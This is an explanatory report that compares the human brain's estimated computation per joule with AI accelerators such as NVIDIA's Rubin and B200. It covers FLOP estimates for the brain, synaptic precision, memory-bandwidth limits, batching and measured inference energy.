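The limit method estimates how much arithmetic an ideal computer could do on 20 watts. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's own summary, gives about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit at the Landauer limit. The figure drops to about 10^21 for 8-bit operations and to about 10^19 for multipliers designed like those in present chips.

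The seven-layer neuron model, scaled to the whole brain, needs 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is more than the limit for 8-bit operations. If a digital computer really needed that much, the brain would have to be doing the same job by some other means. It may be, because a physical process can have a complicated result without erasing many bits. For that reason, Carlsmith doesn't treat the limit as conclusive, though he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed it.

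The communication method looks at how much data the brain moves. Supercomputer operators measure this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a machine follows links while searching a large random network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversed edge:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

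AI Impacts converted its estimate of the brain's TEPS (traversed edges per second) to FLOP/s using data from eight supercomputers, which had a fairly constant 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The AI Impacts estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic one, because a traversed edge in the brain is a synaptic event. Both estimates multiply the rate of synaptic events by a number of FLOPs per event, which is 500 to 600 in the AI Impacts estimate and 1 to 100 in the mechanistic one. The higher multiplier comes from how engineers balanced arithmetic and networking in a handful of supercomputers, not from data on neurons. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the brain's ratio of computation to communication is likely to be.

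Comparing communication capacity can also give a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with NVIDIA's 2017 V100 chip and found that the brain's communication capacity was comparable or lower. If the brain has a similar ratio of computing power to communication capacity, it would perform about 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The TEPS (traversed edges per second) count is still useful as an estimate of how much traffic a simulated brain would create.

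### Carlsmith's conclusions and newer estimates

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10%. These are his own subjective probabilities. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed with one another. He warns that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low numbers.

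Carlsmith's caution is justified because researchers can still simulate very little of what nervous systems do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

Newer estimates vary about as much as older ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17.

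*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts only synaptic operations. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a firing rate of 0.7 per second, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. This is the cleanest recent figure because it doesn't require guessing how many FLOPs each synaptic event is worth.

Two other estimates are much higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.24 × 10^18 by a second method. It gets the first range by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs and by a neuron's maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. This assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, which the brain could not power. Real neurons fire at least a thousand times less often on average. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10^18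 FLOP/s and 4 × 10^16 FLOP/J, which implies 25 watts.

The table converts the estimates to FLOP/J at 20 watts.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOP/J at 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Olin-Ammentorp, one FLOP per synaptic operation | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^12 to 3.5 × 10^13 |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 |
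| AI Impacts, from TEPS | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 4.5 × 10^14 to 1.7 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18 | 4.3 × 10^15 to 3.1 × 10^17 |
| *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* | 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Retina networks, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^18 |
| Seven-layer neuron model, scaled up | 2 × 10^21 | 10^20 |

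Carlsmith's three figures are the most useful for comparison with chips because they come from the most thorough investigation and because a reader can change one of the stated inputs and see the effect.

### How precise is a synapse?

Comparing the brain with chips also means choosing a number format, so the precision of a synapse matters. Bartol and colleagues (2015) put the information held in the strength of a synapse at a minimum of 4.7 bits. Since 2^4.7 is about 26, a synapse can take roughly 26 distinguishable strengths. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives this as 4.7 states per synapse, which would be only 2.2 bits.)

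Other estimates that Carlsmith collected are mostly lower. They include a quarter of a bit, one bit and three to five bits, and experiments cited by Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) suggest that some synapses may have as few as two strengths. The neuron's voltage, which corresponds to the running total in a MAC, seems to have a resolution of 6 to 7 bits. All the estimates in this literature are well below 16 or 32 bits.

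The fairest comparisons with the brain use a chip's FP8 and 4-bit ratings, which differ by about a factor of two on most recent hardware. A synapse with 26 strengths falls between the two formats, since FP4 has seven nonzero magnitudes for each sign and FP8 has more than a hundred. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate. Comparing a synaptic event with an FP32 operation makes the chip look inefficient because the chip uses energy on precision that the synapse doesn't have.

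Synapses are also unreliable, which supports using the shorter format. When a spike arrives, the chance that a release site releases neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%, so a single event often conveys less information than the stored strength would allow. However, the higher FLOP/s estimates assume that each event involves a small simulation of changing currents, whose arithmetic might need more than 8 bits.

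Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's storage by multiplying the same 4.7 bits per synapse by the number of synapses. The result is 59 to 590 terabytes, 200 to 2,000 times the memory of the largest of the 170 AI accelerators he surveyed.

### Where the 20 watts go

Lennie's energy budget for the cortex, as Carlsmith reports it, is roughly this:

| Use | Share of the cortex's energy |
|---|---|
| Keeping neurons at their resting voltage | 28% |
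| Spikes | 13% |
| Pumping sodium and potassium back after spikes | 13% |
| Keeping glia at their resting voltage | 10% |
| Everything else, including learning and cell upkeep | 36% |

The brain uses over a third of its energy to hold cells at their resting voltage. It uses this energy even when no signal arrives, much as a computer draws power when idle.

The share of the brain's energy that goes to communication depends on how communication is defined. AI Impacts used Lennie's figures to estimate that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to sending spikes along axons, and noted that the true share could be much higher. Levy and Calvert's 2021 audit of the human cortex found that communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation, or 97% of the two combined. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites them for a slightly lower share, about 95%. Levy and Calvert's share is so much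 larger than AI Impacts' minimum largely because they count very little as computation, roughly the brain's equivalent of the multiply-accumulate itself.

The full 20 watts is the right denominator for the brain's efficiency, even if only 5% of it goes to computing, because a brain that couldn't move signals would compute nothing useful. Counting only that 5% would make the brain look far more efficient, with 10^15 FLOP/s using one watt, or 10^15 FLOP/J. That would be like rating a chip on the energy its multipliers use and leaving out its wires and memory. A fair comparison also has to include the energy the chip uses to move data.

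Energy per synaptic event is a more reliable measure than FLOP/J because it doesn't depend on how many FLOPs an event is worth. At 10^13 to 10^15 events a second, 20 watts is 2 to 0.02 picojoules per event, including all the brain's overheads. The firing rate can't be much higher than Carlsmith assumes, because the same 20 watts has to power every spike.

### The brain performs no FLOPs

One objection to FLOP/s estimates for the brain is that neurons don't do floating point arithmetic, so the figures describe nothing real. A reader's comment beneath AI Impacts' page gives an example. Simulating a few large molecules and the water around them takes a powerful computer, while a cheap processor can perfectly imitate the Z80, a simple chip from the 1970s. It would be absurd to conclude that the molecules compute more than the Z80, because the number of FLOPs needed to simulate something only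 measures how hard it is to simulate.

Carlsmith gives a similar warning about his own method. NVIDIA's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate its capacity at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times lower. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way if its abilities depend on a coarser level of organization.

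He replies that his estimates don't assume the brain performs FLOPs, or anything like them. The claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is "enough to match" the brain means that a computer of that speed could produce the same outputs from the same inputs. That can be true whatever happens inside a neuron, just as a calculator can give the same answers as an abacus without having beads.

"Equivalent to the brain" is a different and vaguer claim, as Carlsmith's bridge analogy illustrates. It could mean the least computation needed using any method, using a brain-like method, or using software that engineers could actually find. It could also be a loose analogy with a computer's rating. Each meaning would give a different number. An "enough" figure is only a ceiling, since 10^13 might also be enough if 10^15 is.

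Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s, a budget sufficient to do the brain's work, by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. This is the efficiency a digital computer would need to run that budget on the brain's power, not a measure of how efficiently the brain does arithmetic. A machine that reached it on real workloads, with enough memory and the right software, could probably do the brain's work on 20 watts. A better algorithm would lower the required efficiency without any change to the chip or the brain.

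Brains and chips can also be compared by the energy they use for the same task, without counting FLOPs. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models running on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs used clearly less. The comparison favours the models in one respect, because they reach this efficiency only by serving many users at once, while a brain handles one conversation and also sees, balances and keeps the body alive. It also measures only the rate at which words are produced, not how much thought goes into them.

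## How large is the gap at each number format?

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, the middle estimate, it is about 700 times as efficient as NVIDIA's Rubin in FP32, 22 times in FP16, 5 times in FP8 and 2.6 times in dense 4-bit arithmetic. The brain is also about 240 times as efficient as the GPU in Apple's M1 Ultra, if that GPU draws 100 watts. These ratios depend heavily on which estimate of the brain's computation is used. On the low estimate, Rubin at 4 bits is about 40 times as efficient as the brain, and on the high estimate the brain is about 260 times as efficient as Rubin.

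When the brain is ahead, the gap is the factor by which a digital computer's efficiency would have to improve to do the brain's estimated computation on 20 watts. Every chip figure below is a dense peak rating divided by power.

| Chip, format and power | FLOP/J | Low: 10^13 FLOP/s | Middle: 10^15 FLOP/s | High: 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Ultra GPU, FP32, 100 W | 2.1 × 10^11 | brain 2.4× | brain 240× | brain 24,000× |
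| M1 Ultra, whole computer, FP32, 230 W | 9.2 × 10^10 | brain 5.4× | brain 540× | brain 54,000× |
| Rubin, FP32, 1,800 W | 7.2 × 10^10 | brain 6.9× | brain 690× | brain 69,000× |
| Rubin, FP16, 1,800 W | 2.2 × 10^12 | chip 4.4× | brain 22× | brain 2,200× |
| Rubin, FP8, 1,800 W | 9.7 × 10^12 | chip 19× | brain 5.1× | brain 510× |
| Rubin, 4-bit, 1,800 W | 1.9 × 10^13 | chip 39× | brain 2.6× | brain 260× |
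| Rubin rack, 4-bit, 227 kW | 1.1 × 10^13 | chip 22× | brain 4.5× | brain 450× |

If Rubin draws 2,300 watts, each of its single-chip ratios shifts by 28% in the brain's favour, and the middle 4-bit figure becomes 3.3.

We can also use the same numbers to calculate how much arithmetic a chip could do on the brain's power, and how much power it would need to reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Chip and format | FLOP/s on 20 W | Power for 10^15 FLOP/s |
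|---|---|---|
| M1 Ultra GPU, FP32 | 4.2 × 10^12 | 4.7 kW |
| Rubin, FP32 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 14 kW |
| Rubin, FP16 | 4.4 × 10^13 | 450 W |
| Rubin, FP8 | 1.9 × 10^14 | 103 W |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 3.9 × 10^14 | 51 W |

### The brain estimate matters more than the chip

Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, and switching from FP32 to 4 bits on Rubin raises the chip's efficiency by a factor of 270. The choice of chip matters least. Among accelerators with a published or estimated power figure, dense 4-bit efficiency runs from 7.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J for AMD's MI355X to 2.0 × 10^13 for its MI455X, so the brain's lead at the middle of Carlsmith's range varies only between 7-fold and 2.5-fold.

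In 4-bit arithmetic, whether Rubin or the brain is more efficient depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. At the brain's 20 watts, Rubin's peak is 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so Rubin already matches the brain if that rate is enough to do the brain's work. That figure is well inside Carlsmith's range of estimates. In FP32, Rubin reaches only 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 20 watts, so the brain is more efficient on every estimate in the range.

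Counting synaptic events removes part of the uncertainty. If each event corresponds to one MAC, which is two FLOPs, halving Rubin's FLOP/J gives 9.7 trillion MACs per joule at 4 bits. This is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain, 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 accelerators in his survey were below 3.5 trillion, and those that approached or passed it mainly used 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

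Some published gaps are much larger, but they may measure something else. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* puts the brain eight orders of magnitude ahead of the latest chips, based on how close each comes to the Landauer limit rather than on FLOP/J. In FLOP/J, the paper's estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain implies a lead over Rubin of about 16,000-fold at 4 bits and 4 million-fold (under seven orders of magnitude) in FP32.

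### Which format is the right match for a synapse?

The comparison is easy to skew if it ignores precision. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* lists a 2018 research chip called BinarEye at 2.5 × 10^14 operations per joule, five times the brain's middle figure, but those are 1-bit operations, and the chip performs only 0.3 trillion of them per second.

A natural choice for the comparison is the number format closest to a synapse's own precision. The best-known measurement of that precision is by Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a small block of rat hippocampus, a region that forms memories. In a few places, one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals throughout their lives, so any difference in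 their size showed how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Across 17 such pairs, the typical variation was only 8.3%, while synapses across the block differed in size by up to 60-fold. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range, which is equivalent to 4.7 bits.

The sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with each about 17% larger than the one before. A floating point format is a natural comparison because its steps also grow with the size of the number.

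| Format | Typical gap between neighbouring values |
|---|---|
| FP4 (E2M1) | 33% to 50%, and 100% at the bottom |
| 6-bit, with 2 mantissa bits | 14% to 25% |
| Synapse, from Bartol and colleagues | about 17% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 7% to 12.5% |

On this evidence, a synapse is about as precise as a 6-bit number. That includes a sign bit, which the 4.7-bit figure leaves out because all the measured synapses were excitatory. Rubin runs FP6 at the same speed as FP8, so the brain's lead would be about 5-fold on the middle estimate.

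There is a good case for comparing synapses with a lower-precision format. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) used a newer method and found 24 distinguishable synapse sizes, or 4.1 to 4.59 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* also found 24 in one part of the hippocampus but only five, or 2 bits, in another. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or 4 to 10 states, across several mammals. For rat hippocampus it estimates 2.7 to 2.8 bits, and attributes the difference from the higher figures to the method of estimation. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) compares synapses with 4-bit integers, which have 16 possible values, and notes that the number of synaptic states is still disputed.

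A synapse also can't use its full precision on a single spike, because it releases neurotransmitter at random. If each spike has probability p of causing a release, the relative noise after n spikes is the square root of (1 − p)/(np). When p is 0.5, the noise from a single spike is as large as the average signal. Bartol and colleagues calculate that reducing the noise to 8.3% by averaging takes 145 spikes, or 2.4 minutes at one spike a second. When p is 0.1, it takes 1,306 spikes, or nearly 22 minutes. A chip's 4-bit multiplication gives the same answer every time, so it may well be more precise per event than a synapse.

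The argument for a higher-precision format is that a synapse does more than apply a weight. Signals take different times to travel along different connections, and the delays can carry information. *Exploiting heterogeneous delays for efficient computation in low-bit neural networks* (2025) trained artificial networks on tasks where timing matters, including SHD. Networks with 4-bit weights and 5-bit delays scored 94.04% on SHD, in line with the best networks of that kind. Networks without delays did relatively poorly, however precise their weights were. But some networks matched the full-precision result with 4.58 to 7.58 bits per connection, counting weights and delays together, which supports using short formats. Learning also requires more precision, because many small adjustments have to accumulate before a synapse changes noticeably.

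Another approach is to ignore synapses and use the shortest format in which an AI model still works well. Language models can now train mostly in 4 bits, but if 15% of the arithmetic stays in BF16, Rubin's peak efficiency falls to about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The brain's lead in the middle case is then 5.6-fold, close to the result of the 6-bit match. Fivefold is therefore a better summary of the middle case at peak than 2.6-fold, though the difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain.

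The number format and the brain estimate should be chosen together, because the arithmetic behind Carlsmith's high estimate may need 16 bits, while 4 bits could be plenty for his low one. Pairing them this way widens the range, from Rubin being 39 times as efficient as the brain under the low estimate to the brain being 2,200 times as efficient as Rubin under the high one.

### Sharma's comparison with sustained efficiency

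Sachin Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead of AI hardware doing sustained work, a factor of roughly 30 to 3,000. Sharma assumes that the hardware delivers 10^12 FLOP/J and that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Those inputs actually give slightly more:

5 × 10^13 ÷ 10^12 = 50, and 5 × 10^15 ÷ 10^12 = 5,000

Sharma's illustration understates the brain's lead. In it, a 20-watt cortex outperforms "several hundred to several thousand watts" of AI hardware, but at 10^12 FLOP/J the inputs imply 1,000 to 100,000 watts, which is 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude more than the cortex uses.

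The bigger issue is that Sharma's range for the brain starts at Carlsmith's best guess, which leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range. With a brain estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, the same hardware would be twice as efficient as the brain.

Sharma gets the round hardware figure by lowering peak ratings to account for data movement, cooling and idle time. Whether it is too low depends on the format. It is 79% of a Rubin rack's FP16 peak, which few real workloads would reach, but only 9% of the rack's 4-bit peak. Sharma also cites a range of 10^12 to 10^13 for production systems, and using the top of that range would reduce the gap to between 5-fold and 500-fold.

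Sharma's table of peak ratings needs correcting before reuse because its FP8 and FP4 figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 chip are about twice those in the datasheets. NVIDIA rates a board of eight B200s at 36 petaFLOPS in FP16, 72 in FP8 and 144 in FP4, all assuming sparsity, with up to 1,000 watts per chip. Lenovo Press lists the dense ratings, which are half as high.

| B200 format | Sharma, sparse | Datasheet, sparse | Datasheet, dense | Brain's middle lead, dense |
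|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 4 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^12 | 22× |
| FP8 | 2 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 11× |
| FP4 | 4 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^12 | 5.6× |

The error makes Blackwell look more efficient than Rubin in 4-bit arithmetic, and Sharma attributes this to Rubin's higher power draw. On the dense ratings, Rubin is 2.2 times as efficient as the B200 at 1,800 watts and 1.7 times as efficient at 2,300 watts. Sharma's main result doesn't depend on these rows, because it uses the 10^12 figure.

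NVIDIA's own document overstates the board's FP32 speed by a factor of a thousand. It lists 600 petaFLOPS, which would make the B200 more efficient than the middle estimate for the brain at full 32-bit precision. Lenovo Press gives 75 teraFLOPS per chip, so the speed of the eight-chip board must be 600 teraFLOPS.

### Should food and the body count?

What the power figure includes can change the gap as much as the number format does. NVIDIA lists a maximum draw of about 14.3 kilowatts for a complete eight-chip B200 server. At that power, the server's dense FP4 efficiency is 5.0 × 10^12 FLOP/J, and the brain's lead under the middle estimate grows from 5.6-fold to 10-fold.

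The brain has overheads too, and counting them along with the chip's changes the comparison a lot. The brain needs a body, which uses about 100 watts, and the body needs food. Photosynthesis stores about 1% of the sunlight that reaches a plant, and feeding plants to animals loses roughly another 90%. A good solar panel converts about 20% of sunlight to electricity, and the grid loses about a tenth of that on the way to a computer.

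| What counts | Brain, middle estimate | Rubin, dense 4-bit | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain against chip | 5 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^13 | brain 2.6× |
| Whole body against rack | 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^13 | about equal |
| Sunlight, plant diet | 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^12 | chip 20× |
| Sunlight, meat diet | 10^10 | 2.0 × 10^12 | chip 200× |

The gap also depends on which machine is compared. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, gets about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP/J in FP64, so a whole person is about 560 times as efficient on the middle estimate. If we count the sunlight used to grow the person's food, the person is still about 30 times as efficient on a plant diet and 3 times as efficient on a meat diet. But FP64 is far more precise than anything in the brain, and nobody would choose it to run an AI model.

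The right boundary depends on the question. Energy losses in digestion and farming are irrelevant when comparing neurons with transistors, just as a solar panel's inefficiency doesn't count against the processor it powers. These losses matter more when comparing the energy needed to do a job, although a person replaced by a machine still needs food.

A comparison that includes farming the brain's food should also include making the chips. NVIDIA estimates that producing one eight-chip B200 board emits 2,274 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Running the chips at full power for a month would emit about as much on a grid that releases 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so manufacturing adds little over a working life of several years.

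The comparison should also include the energy used for learning. People often compare the energy used to train a model with the power of an adult brain, which mixes joules with watts. Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy a person uses in 25 years, about 22 megawatt-hours at 100 watts, with that of training a model with 10 billion parameters. Sharma estimates 83 gigawatt-hours for a leading model of 2026, about 3,800 times as much. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model after training it once, while each person has to learn separately. Counting evolution would make the brain's total vastly larger, but evolution is arguably closer to the engineers' work of designing the learning program than to a training run.

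Even a large gap may not matter much economically. A machine that used 10,000 times the brain's power would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what a worker might earn. At Rubin's 4-bit peak, matching the high brain estimate would take about 5 kilowatts, or 51 cents an hour, and matching the middle estimate would cost half a cent an hour. A commenter on *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point, calling $2,000 a year per AI agent "nothing". That would buy about 2.3 kilowatts of continuous power at the same price. Chips and buildings would cost extra, and more efficient chips would not supply the software.

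## What changes when moving data is counted?

Peak FLOP/J overstates a chip's efficiency on real work because it is calculated as if every number were already at the multiplier that needs it. A language model's weights are stored in HBM, and fetching one 4-bit weight takes over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying by it. Chips partly offset this by using each fetched weight for many users at once. When NVIDIA's B200 ran a language model for more than a hundred users, it reached 9% to 19% of its peak BF16 efficiency. With a single user, a chip can fall below 1% of its peak. Even so, models use no more energy than a brain on some tasks that both perform.

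### The energy cost of fetching a number

A chip keeps numbers in several places, and a read from a larger or more distant store takes more energy. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) predicted the energy use of language models from the measured energy of operations like these on NVIDIA's A100, and its predictions were within 3% to 7% of actual use. On the A100, one FP16 multiply-accumulate (MAC) takes 1.4 picojoules.

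| Where the number is | Energy to read 16 bits | Compared with one MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Memory inside one core | 25 pJ | 18 times |
| Cache shared by all cores | 75 pJ | 54 times |
| HBM | 210 pJ | 150 times |

The HBM figure works out to 13 picojoules per bit, about two thirds of which is used to move the bit across the chip after it leaves the memory. Newer memory uses less energy. Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, give 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e alone, about three quarters of which is used in wires inside the memory stack. At that rate, fetching a 4-bit weight takes 14 picojoules. Rubin at its dense 4-bit peak uses 0.05 picojoules per FLOP, or 0.1 per MAC, so fetching a weight takes about 130 times as much energy as using it in one MAC.

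That ratio is approximate because Rubin has HBM4 instead of HBM3e, and moving data across the chip takes additional energy. But Rubin must use less than the A100's 13 picojoules per bit. At that rate, reading at its full 19.2 terabytes per second would take 2,000 watts, more than the 1,800 assumed for the whole chip.

Memory accounts for an even larger share of the energy in small, efficient chips. The method in *Any-Rate* (2026) gives about 120 millijoules per token for a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B on a chip that performs 88 trillion operations per joule. The model's 7 billion MACs account for only about 0.1 millijoules of that.

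### How often must a chip reuse each weight?

Memory also limits speed. Rubin can multiply far faster than it can read:

19.2 × 10^12 bytes/s × 2 weights per byte = 3.84 × 10^13 weights per second

35 × 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 2 FLOPs per MAC = 1.75 × 10^16 MACs per second

1.75 × 10^16 ÷ 3.84 × 10^13 ≈ 456

Each weight read from HBM must be used in roughly 450 multiplications to keep the arithmetic units busy, or about 510 if NVFP4's shared scales are loaded too. The H100 needs only about 295 in FP8, because arithmetic throughput has since grown faster than memory bandwidth.

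The roofline model is the usual way to express this limit, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) applies it to language models. In this model, a chip's speed is the smaller of its peak and the product of its memory bandwidth and the FLOPs it performs per byte read. If Rubin uses each 4-bit weight once per read, it performs 4 FLOPs per byte, which limits it to 7.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.2% of its dense 4-bit peak.

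### Batching and its limits

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. In prefill, the chip handles all the prompt's tokens together and reuses the weights across them, so a 2,000-token prompt uses each weight 2,000 times. In decode, each new token depends on the one before it, so for a single user the chip has to read every active weight to produce one token.

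Batching fixes this by processing requests from many users together. The chip reads each weight once and multiplies it by each user's current number. A batch of 456 users would in principle keep Rubin's 4-bit units fully busy.

In practice, decode falls short of that because each user has a key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. The chip rereads it for every new token and can't share it between users. For Llama 3 70B, the cache takes 1.3 GB for a conversation of 4,096 tokens in FP16, by Patel and Singh's figures. The model's weights take 35 GB in 4 bits, which leaves room in Rubin's 288 GB of memory for about 190 such caches. Each step then reads the whole memory, which takes 15 milliseconds, and performs 2.7 × 10^13 FLOPs. That comes to 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 5% of the peak.

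Some newer models compress this cache about tenfold. At that size, 456 users would need 96 GB of reads per step, and the chip could reach about 36% of its peak. Long conversations have the opposite effect. At 128,000 tokens, one uncompressed cache takes 43 GB, and only five users fit.

Batching also helps mixture-of-experts models less, because different users' tokens need different weights. If each token needs a tenth of the weights, each weight is used about 45 times on average in a batch of 450 users.

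Small batches waste arithmetic as well. Matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, so the chip pads small batches with zeros and multiplies those too. When Karfakis and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 with batches of 1 to 32, the chip performed up to 64 times as many matrix FLOPs as the model needed. The padding took up to a fifth of the energy spent on computing and moving data.

How long users will wait also limits batch size, because larger batches delay each person's next token. Karfakis and colleagues simulated 144 A100s running DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, at 15 or more tokens per second for each user. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed cut the energy per token by 31%, while doubling memory bandwidth cut it by 26%. Memory is usually the tighter constraint in decode, but faster arithmetic saved more energy here because it allowed larger batches.

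### The gap when nothing is reused

A brain has no equivalent of batching, because it serves one person. The closest comparison is a chip that reads each weight from HBM and uses it once:

Rubin: 3.84 × 10^13 weights per second ÷ 1,800 W = 2.1 × 10^10 weights per joule

Brain: 10^14 synapses × 1 spike per second ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^12 synaptic events per joule

The brain handles about 230 times as many weights per joule as the chip. At the same 4-bit precision, its advantage was only 2.6-fold based on the chip's peak FLOP/J and the middle estimate for the brain, so the energy used to access the weights matters far more here than the energy used for arithmetic.

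The result depends on how often neurons fire. The next table shows the gap for 10^14 synapses at both ends of Carlsmith's range of firing rates, at Lennie's estimate of 0.16, and at several batch sizes. It leaves out the key-value cache, which would lower the chip's efficiency more as the batch grows.

| Users in the batch | 1 spike per second | 0.16 per second | 0.1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
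| 1 | brain 230× | brain 38× | brain 23× |
| 16 | brain 15× | brain 2.3× | brain 1.5× |
| 64 | brain 3.7× | chip 1.7× | chip 2.7× |
| 256 | chip 1.1× | chip 6.8× | chip 11× |

A brain with 10^15 synapses would be ten times more efficient in every cell of the table. Rubin, however, would probably draw less than 1,800 watts while it was mostly waiting for memory. H100s draw 34% to 60% of their rated power during decode, and the same share for Rubin would shrink the 230-fold gap to between 80-fold and 140-fold.

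Batching reduces the energy used per conversation when many users share one model, because their conversations all use the same weights. If every user had a separate model with its own weights, as every person has a separate brain, the first row of the table would apply to the chip.

### Measured efficiency

Dividing a model's arithmetic per token by its measured energy per token gives the FLOP/J it achieves. A dense model performs about two FLOPs per parameter per token. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on H100 and B200 chips in 1,858 configurations. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 versions of open models on six kinds of hardware. The table converts three of these results to FLOP/J, all in BF16, and adds Adiletta and colleagues' best case for an H100. The last column uses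 the middle estimate for the brain, 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J.

| Test | Energy per token | FLOP/J | Share of dense peak | Brain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, one user, eight H100s | 33 J | 4.2 × 10^9 | 0.3% | 12,000× |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning, batch of 128, one B200 | 0.31 J | 2.1 × 10^11 | 9% | 240× |
| Qwen 3 32B, chat, batch of 512, one B200 | 0.15 J | 4.2 × 10^11 | 19% | 120× |
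| Large matrix multiplication alone, one H100 | not applicable | 1.0 × 10^12 | 71% | 50× |

These figures slightly understate the chips' efficiency because they include the energy used to process the prompt but count only the FLOPs used to generate the answer. They also cover only the GPU's power. Yang and Armour cite Google's finding that serving its models takes about 1.7 times the energy of the active accelerators when host computers, idle machines and the building are included.

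Tests agree that batching cuts the energy per token, but not on how much. Going from 1 user to 64 on an H100 cut it by a factor of 43 to 47 in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). Going from 1 to 16 on an H200 cut it by a factor of 12.6 for a small mixture-of-experts model in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). Both reductions are close to the most that sharing could save. Yang and Armour found a smaller average reduction, by a factor of 6.6, between one user and a fully loaded server. Their test used long mathematics and coding answers, whose growing caches limit how many requests fit in memory. In a separate test, the energy per token rose by a factor of 2 to 4.9 between the start and the end of long outputs.

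Lower precision also saves less energy in practice than on the datasheet. FP8 doubles the peak FLOP/J of an H100, but Yang and Armour measured an average saving of 27% across 28 pairs of models. Chung and colleagues found that at batch sizes of 8 to 16, FP8 models used a median of 30% more energy than BF16 ones, because the chip spent energy converting between formats and had too little work to use its faster FP8 units. At batch sizes above 64, they used a median of 11% less.

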